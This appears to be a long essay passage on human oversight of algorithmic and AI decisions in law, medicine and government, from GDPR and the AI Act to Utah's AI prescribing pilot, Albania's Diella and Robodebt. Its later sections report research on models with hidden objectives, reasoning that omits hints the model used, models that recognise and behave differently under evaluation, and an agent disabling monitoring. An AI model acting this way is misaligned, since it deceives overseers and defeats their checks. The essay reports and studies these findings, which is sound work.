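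Governments could improve the overseers' working conditions. Researchers often recommend training reviewers to recognise bias and giving them clear instructions on when to intervene. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise helps, but the best group's extra experience took years to acquire and still did not protect them very well.

Overseers also need time, but they have tight schedules and many cases, as Green told the *Financial Times* in an interview that the Ford School summarises in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. An agency that bought the program to save on staff will be reluctant to pay for that.

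Giving overseers the authority to refuse a machine's decision costs less and may matter more. The Polish clerks already had this authority by law, but their supervisors asked them for reasons only when they changed the computer's result. An office could also ask clerks to justify a random selection of the results they accept, so that agreeing with the computer is no longer the safe choice.

A right of appeal would make better use of the same overseers. In the invented example, suppose that 60 of the 100 people with harmful decisions complain, along with 300 of the 9,900 others. The overseers now have 360 files, and one in six is harmful instead of one in a hundred. If they judge exactly as well as the bold overseers, they stop 18 harmful decisions and 15 harmless ones, so more than half of their stops are right. They catch fewer harmful decisions than the bold overseers did, but they can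 spend almost 28 times as long on each file, which ought to improve their judgement. The Panoptykon Foundation recommended a right of appeal for the unemployed in 2015. Appeals do not help when people can't tell that something has harmed them, as in Lem's story of the tooth medicine.

Other critics want to examine the system as a whole, because some faults are invisible in any single file. Suppose a program refuses loans to 12 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men with equally good records. Each refusal may look reasonable to the person reviewing it. But a sample of 5,000 women and 5,000 men would show 600 refusals against 500, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 samples. The European study supports this approach, since the choice of program reduced bias and the reviewer did not. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on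 discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own account, therefore calls for more than human checks.

An audit gives no immediate help to a woman whose loan the program has wrongly refused, and auditors find only the differences they decide to look for. A person reading her file may notice that the bank confused her with her sister last year. Audits and case review catch different mistakes, so Green's criticism is a better argument against relying on case review than for ending it.

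An audit can also test the human overseers. Walter (2023) proposed in a policy brief that agencies should test human oversight before depending on it, and should not rely on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Airports already test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and counting how many they notice. A job centre could slip 50 deliberately wrong profiles into its clerks' work. If the clerks caught 15, the office could estimate that they catch somewhere between a sixth and two-fifths of such errors. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it measures, at little cost, what agencies would otherwise assume, though it does not help with errors that no tester has imagined.

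### The law in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the European Union's two main rules on the subject, began to apply in May 2018, days before the Polish ruling. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

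*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, explains that the word "solely" caused difficulty. If a clerk's click is enough to make a decision partly human, a company can easily avoid the rule through nominal oversight. It would have a legal reason to employ an overseer, but not to give that person any time to review decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

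The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording that the law firm Michalsons quotes from the ruling. Otherwise OQ could not have found out how SCHUFA calculated the score, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would not have had to explain. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption covered SCHUFA's scoring.

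Under the ruling, what people do with a score matters, not only who formally signs the decision. By that standard, a job centre where clerks accept more than 99 per cent of results would find it hard to claim that its clerks, rather than the computer, make the decisions, although the Polish scores came from the state's own system, not an outside agency. But the ruling also gives companies a reason to have staff overrule scores more often. A lender might do this without its staff overruling scores any more wisely, and the European experiment suggests that this would not make its decisions fairer.

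Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The act classes as high-risk many systems that governments and companies use for hiring, credit and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

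These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For high-risk AI inside other products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope.

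Articles 14 and 26 address several complaints about the Polish system. A clerk would need training and real authority, and the ministry could not keep the system's limits secret from the people overseeing it. But neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. A well-trained official with a clear display, a stop button and knowledge of automation bias could still approve nearly everything. The law requires the conditions for effective oversight, which are easier to check than whether the oversight works.

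### An AI that prescribes acne cream

In October 2026 Utah began an experiment in gradually removing human oversight. The state authorised Nolla Health to let an AI issue new prescriptions for acne treatments, under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An adult answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a list of approved skin treatments. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

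For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For about the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. Published accounts differ on some details. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), one physician approves each of the early prescriptions. But according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which follows the company's own announcement, two physicians independently approve each prescription, and the last stage uses a monthly sample of 10 per cent plus every case with a side effect.

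To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, no serious adverse events and 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the physicians. The Polish case makes it obvious that physicians who approve almost everything without much thought would easily meet the agreement target. Poor oversight would then count as evidence that the AI needs less oversight. The state could avoid this by having physicians write their own prescription before they see the AI's. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, but that figure has the same problem unless the clinicians decided first.

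The condition about adverse events proves less than it seems to, because the groups are small. If one patient in 100 would suffer a serious reaction, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 patients would. With 500 patients, that chance falls to less than 1 per cent. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, a group of 500 would probably include no cases.

The agreement rate in Utah's earlier experiment depends heavily on how officials count agreement. Doctronic has used AI there to handle renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. According to Human Progress, at least one of two reviewing physicians agreed with 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, and physicians judged 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious.

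The 97 per cent is less impressive than it would be for a single reviewer, because it excludes only the renewals to which both physicians objected. If each had objected to one renewal in six, independently of the other, both would have objected to about 3 per cent, and the published figure would have been the same. Physicians tend to have doubts about the same patients, so each probably objected to fewer than one in six, but the published figure doesn't show how many fewer.

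Doctors outside the project also objected. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the renewal pilot to be suspended, saying it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. Board members helped plan the acne pilot, and the company must send the state monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises questions under federal law, which a state cannot waive, such as whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

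Once physicians check only a sample of prescriptions, they are no longer a brake in Lem's sense. With a 10 per cent sample, a single harmful prescription has a one in ten chance of review, and the review comes after the patient has received the cream, so sampling is a very poor way to protect a particular person. It is a reasonable way to find a repeated fault, because if the AI makes the same mistake with 30 patients, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

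For acne, this may be acceptable. Most of the treatments' side effects appear quickly on the patient's face, the patient can stop using the cream, and the AI has only a few treatments to choose from. Government decisions are rarely so easy to reverse, and their effects often take longer to appear than the pilot, which ends on 5 October 2027, will last.

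## Opaque AI in government and the economy, 2015 to 2026

Lem imagined a machine that governed a whole society and that nobody could explain. By 2026 engineers routinely built machines they could explain only in part, but governments had given them far less authority than that. Most of those in public use did narrow tasks, and the one with the highest-ranking title, a minister in Albania, had made no known decisions.

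### A function that nobody wrote

A bank that trains a neural network to judge loan applications starts with a few things that people have written: a layout for the network, a measure of error and a rule for adjusting the weights. Take the smallest possible network, which has one weight w and predicts y as w·x. If the error is the square of the amount by which the prediction misses, the usual rule is

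new w = w − η · 2(w·x − y) · x

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Suppose x is 2, the right answer is 3, η is 0.1 and w starts at 1. The network predicts 2, so the rule raises w to 1.4. The next prediction is 2.8, so the rule raises w to 1.48. After a few more steps, w is very close to 1.5.

When a network has only one weight, anyone can see what it has learned. If a second weight v is added, so that the prediction is v·w·x, the weights 1 and 1.5 give exactly the same answers as 3 and 0.5. Training usually starts from random values, so two runs of the same large network can end with very different weights and nearly the same behaviour. The engineers know every step of the training procedure, but they don't choose the final weights, and they find out what the network does mainly by trying it. Ashby was in the same position with his homeostat, and Lem expected this to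 be true of all very complex regulators.

Companies also make their systems more opaque by keeping them secret, because disclosure can help competitors and attackers. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the technical opacity would remain even if they published everything, because the weights alone may not reveal why a model gave a particular answer.

### What researchers can see inside

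Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's fairly small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model using units that each tend to stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a capital city. Then they traced how these units influenced one another as the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated the units for Texas, and these, together with units for capitals, produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas units with units for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step towards its answer.

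The method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts tried, and took a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. Even at two hours for every 50 words, a 300,000-word file on a steelworks would take 12,000 hours, not counting the connections between distant pages.

Looking for one particular fault is more realistic. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result does not show how much looking inside the model helped.

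Lem's machine found correlations in statistics without looking for causes, and it could not explain its actions. If asked about a falling birth rate, a current system could read the genetics literature, identify a possible interaction between two medicines, propose an experiment to test for it, and explain its reasoning.

But the explanation may not match what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of units estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had done this, the model gave the school method of carrying the one. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, the figure was 39 per cent.

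Many organisations use simpler methods that explain an output afterwards. Some methods approximate the network with a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, and others score how much each input contributed. Tran notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and considers many of these explanations plausible rationalisations.

Tran's example is a network that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the picture. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues had trained it badly on purpose to see whether an explanation would help people notice. Before seeing an explanation, 10 of 27 participants trusted the network. After seeing one that highlighted the snow, only 3 did. A rough explanation can therefore expose a bad decision, but a sensible-looking explanation is much weaker evidence that a decision is good, because the network may have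 relied on something the explanation left out.

### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025 Albania's government launched a chatbot called Diella, meaning "sun", to help people use its website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member that would make public tenders completely free of corruption.

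The legal change was much smaller. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella. Any authority the chatbot has is therefore his, and he can overrule it. The newspaper quotes a Facebook user who predicted, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

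Under the plan, Diella is to help draft the terms of tenders, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check bidders' documents. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* explains that Diella will only make recommendations, that a specialist in public purchasing must check them at every step before they take effect, and that the system will record how it reached them.

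This could stop an official from losing a rival bidder's paperwork. It does less to prevent corruption that starts earlier, when a ministry decides what it needs. Suppose a ministry insists on a contractor that has built three hospitals in the past five years, and only one firm has done so. Even a machine that applied the rules honestly would give that firm the contract. Diella could question the requirement, but the expert could reject its objection.

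Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has so far made few decisions that anyone could overrule. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, describes it as still a chatbot and quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Diella had not yet started work on tenders in August 2026, and the government had not fully explained how it would work.

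By then prosecutors had accused senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They charged the agency's director and deputy director, but IntelliNews reported that none of the accused had been indicted and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Even so, the case weakens Rama's promise, because the people who write Diella's instructions and maintain its records can still be bribed.

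Diella has been more useful as a symbol. Its avatar, which has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, has addressed parliament from a screen. Bisha is suing the government for €1 million. She says she agreed to the use of her face and voice only for the website's assistant, and only for a year. The government rejects her claim. In September 2026 Rama was still promoting the project at the United Nations General Assembly as a way to make the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

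### Machines that draft laws and advise cabinets

Albania has also used AI to translate its laws and align them with European Union law, as Brojka notes in *AI in public Procurement* (2026). Lawyers can check such work by comparing the texts.

In October 2023 the 36 members of the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. After it became law, Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a short request. His colleagues hadn't known this, but they could read the ordinance and could have voted against it, and a court needs only the text to apply it.

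This makes drafting laws a fairly safe job for an opaque machine, as long as legislators have time to read the drafts. It would be less safe if a ministry sent parliament 3,000 pages a week. Even a short law can have effects that nobody foresees from reading it, though that was also true when people wrote all laws.

In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The ministers still make the decisions, but they meet in private, so the public can't tell how often they reject the system's advice or whether they are right to.

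Ministers who usually follow good advice may still be in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Deference becomes disempowerment when it leads people to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. By this test, a minister may be fine accepting a forecast of steel prices, but has probably given up too much control if the system decides how many jobs a lower price is worth.

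### Benefits, debts and prison sentences

The clearest transfers of authority have been in routine decisions about individuals. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to pick out risky applications for childcare benefit, which officials then checked by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official who received a high-risk file got no information about why the program had chosen it. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score.

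The officials could clear a family, but many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over small mistakes, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after years of work by parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament. The program was only part of the cause. Officials also applied an all-or-nothing rule under which a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing signature, and they had pursued many families without using the program.

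Australia did similar damage with simple arithmetic. From 2015, its welfare agency checked benefit claims by dividing a person's yearly income by 26 and treating the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system counted A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, and the agency demanded repayment. Under this scheme, known as Robodebt, the agency wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

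Members of an appeals tribunal began overruling these debts in 2017. The government accepted each decision and kept sending the letters. An appeal would have led to a binding public ruling, but it never filed one. It gave up the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court. So people can understand a system perfectly and have the power to reverse its decisions, yet fail to stop it if each reversal affects only one case.

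American courts use risk scores when they sentence people. COMPAS, the best-known program, uses a defendant's record and other information to estimate how likely he is to commit another crime. Its owner keeps the formula secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it, but only with written warnings about its limits and never as the deciding factor. Rost points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the program if its owner disclosed it, and that several places have restricted or withdrawn such tools.

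### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes any use of black boxes for decisions like these. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that explaining the models afterwards can't solve the problem. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of those.

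She wants courts and banks to use models that people can read from the start, and gives an example that predicts rearrest within two years:

| Defendant | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Male, aged 18 to 20 | Rearrest |
| Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences | Rearrest |
| Otherwise, more than three earlier offences | Rearrest |
| Anyone else | No rearrest |

On data from Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. That may not be a high standard, since Rost cites a study in which COMPAS did only slightly better than untrained volunteers. But with the list, a defendant could point out that the court had counted an offence he didn't commit. Rudin's team also built a readable model for credit decisions and reports that it was as accurate as the best black boxes the team tried.

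Lem had no evidence of how much worse a regulator would do if it were simple enough to understand. Simple models seem to predict crimes or unpaid loans from a short list of facts about a person almost as well as black boxes do. But nobody has found short rules that come close to a large network at translation or reading medical images. An economy includes both kinds of problem, so a government could reasonably refuse a black box for deciding benefits and still want one for forecasting.

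A readable rule can also be unjust. Rudin's example predicts rearrest for every 19-year-old man who comes before the court, even if it is his first offence. Readers can at least see this and argue about it.

### Does a legitimate decision need an explanation?

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale described the problem mainly as one of secrecy. Banks, search companies and credit agencies collect more and more information about people, who can find out very little about these companies. He distinguished between keeping information behind locked doors and passwords, forbidding its disclosure by law, and burying it in thousands of pages. People do all of these things on purpose, so regulators can order them to stop. Pasquale wanted companies to open their methods to inspectors.

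John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law, made a more general argument about "algocracy", or government by algorithm, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He held that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand the reasons for them. Algorithms increasingly prevent both, he argued, so relying on them threatens the legitimacy of government even when the decisions are good. He considered refusing to use such systems and several ways of living with them, but had little confidence in any of these remedies.

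Danaher also separates worry about hidden data collection from worry about systems that people can't understand. Lem draws a similar distinction between cryptocracy and the black box, but that isn't evidence that Danaher had read Lem.

Very few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, so Danaher's premise can't require every citizen to understand every decision. A more modest version would require that someone can give the affected person reasons for a decision and answer objections to them. Critics reply that human officials don't reliably meet this standard either. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that people were holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers.

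A 2005 psychology experiment gives this reply some support. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Haiku's story about carrying the one is similar.

Courts handle this problem without relying on anyone's self-knowledge. A judge must write down reasons, and a higher court checks them against the law and the facts, whatever went through the judge's mind. Officials could judge a machine's written reasons the same way, on their merits. This would work when the reasons are enough to settle a single case, such as a loan refused because the applicant already owes more than he earns. It would not reveal a bias that auditors can find only by comparing many cases.

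### Testing machines like medicines

Another reply to Danaher is that people accept many things they can't explain, as long as they have been tested well. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often works this way. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades, for example, without being sure why it steadies patients' moods. Tran points to clinical trials, approval in stages, monitoring after a drug goes on sale, and compensation for people it harms. In this view, trust in a drug comes more from the institutions around it than from understanding its chemistry.

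The comparison suits some AI systems well. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the FDA's the best for accountability, because the agency can inspect evidence before authorising a device, collect reports of harm and order recalls. He stresses that the ratings are his own judgement.

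The comparison needs many similar cases with measurable results. If a system makes no serious errors in n independent tests, its true error rate is probably (with 95 per cent confidence) below about 3/n. A bank that checks 3,000 loans and finds no serious errors can therefore conclude that they probably affect fewer than about one loan in a thousand. But a minister can't repeat the closure of a steelworks thousands of times, and even last year's closures took place in a different economy. Testing can therefore justify trusting a machine with routine decisions long before it can justify trusting one with the rare, large decisions that Lem's supreme regulator would make.

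Drugs also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, but Rost reports that advanced AI models can recognise when they are being evaluated, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and adjust their behaviour. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during the test. Researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and governments could likewise monitor AI systems in use. Monitoring can also fail, for instance if an AI agent can switch off the monitoring system.

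Rost concludes that the remedy depends on the kind of opacity. Disclosure would largely solve the problem with COMPAS, but not with a system that its overseers can't evaluate even with full access. He contrasts this with nuclear inspections. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as clever as the engineers who built them, but a test of an AI can show that it has an ability, not that it lacks one. Rost can't tell from his six cases whether the most capable systems are hard to govern because they are capable or because their makers mostly govern themselves, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

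### When institutions no longer need people

All of these proposals assume that governments want to serve people and need only the right tools and rules. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues question that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of society without any machine seizing power or any government handing it over.

Firms and ministries replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better, because otherwise they fall behind their competitors. As a result, people do less of the work, pay a smaller share of the taxes, and fill fewer posts in the army and administration. Governments have depended on people for all of these, which has given them a reason beyond elections to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. They lose that reason if they no longer depend on people. Votes and consumer choices also have less influence, because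 people have less money to spend and understand less of what their institutions are doing.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect institutions to correct one another. A state might normally restrain companies that ignore people's interests, but this will be difficult if it depends on those companies for tax revenue and uses their machines to write its rules. The companies can also use their wealth to influence both the law and public opinion.

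Lem imagined people gradually giving up their decisions to a machine that always advised them well, without anyone seizing power. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the advice only has to be good for the organisation that follows it, not for people in general. Their references do not include Lem.

States that live on oil are a partial test of how a state funded by AI might treat its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, compares such a future state with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' work and so, it argues, have little incentive to look after those citizens. The paper goes too far in claiming that most of them live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens. But a ruler with oil can be generous without having to hold elections. Norway was a democracy long before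 it found oil and still is one, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from.

The paper proposes that governments pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to help citizens. It calls this a "token tax", after the small pieces of text that language models process. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but the tax would also make the state depend on AI for its income, which is the condition the paper warns about. A later government that no longer needed its citizens could keep the tax and stop the payments.

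Some critics think politics can prevent all this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this view. They no longer work or serve in the army, yet democratic governments spend large sums on them, largely because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and who would resist if a government cancelled elections. No country has tried to keep elections going when hardly anyone's work is needed.

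Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as driving society by itself. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and leave out negative feedback such as protests, strikes and new laws. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, much as a rumour can start a bank run. Jedlička therefore expects serious conflict, possibly before machines can replace most people, with different outcomes in different countries.

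He is right that the scenario includes too little resistance. But resistance requires leverage, and the scenario is about people losing theirs. In October 1972 Chile's truck owners could threaten Allende's government because it had no other way to move most of the country's food. If people supply only a tenth of what a government needs, even a general strike deprives it of no more than that tenth. Lem's point about late corrections also applies here. Protests that could have changed the course of events while employers still needed the protesters may achieve little ten years later.
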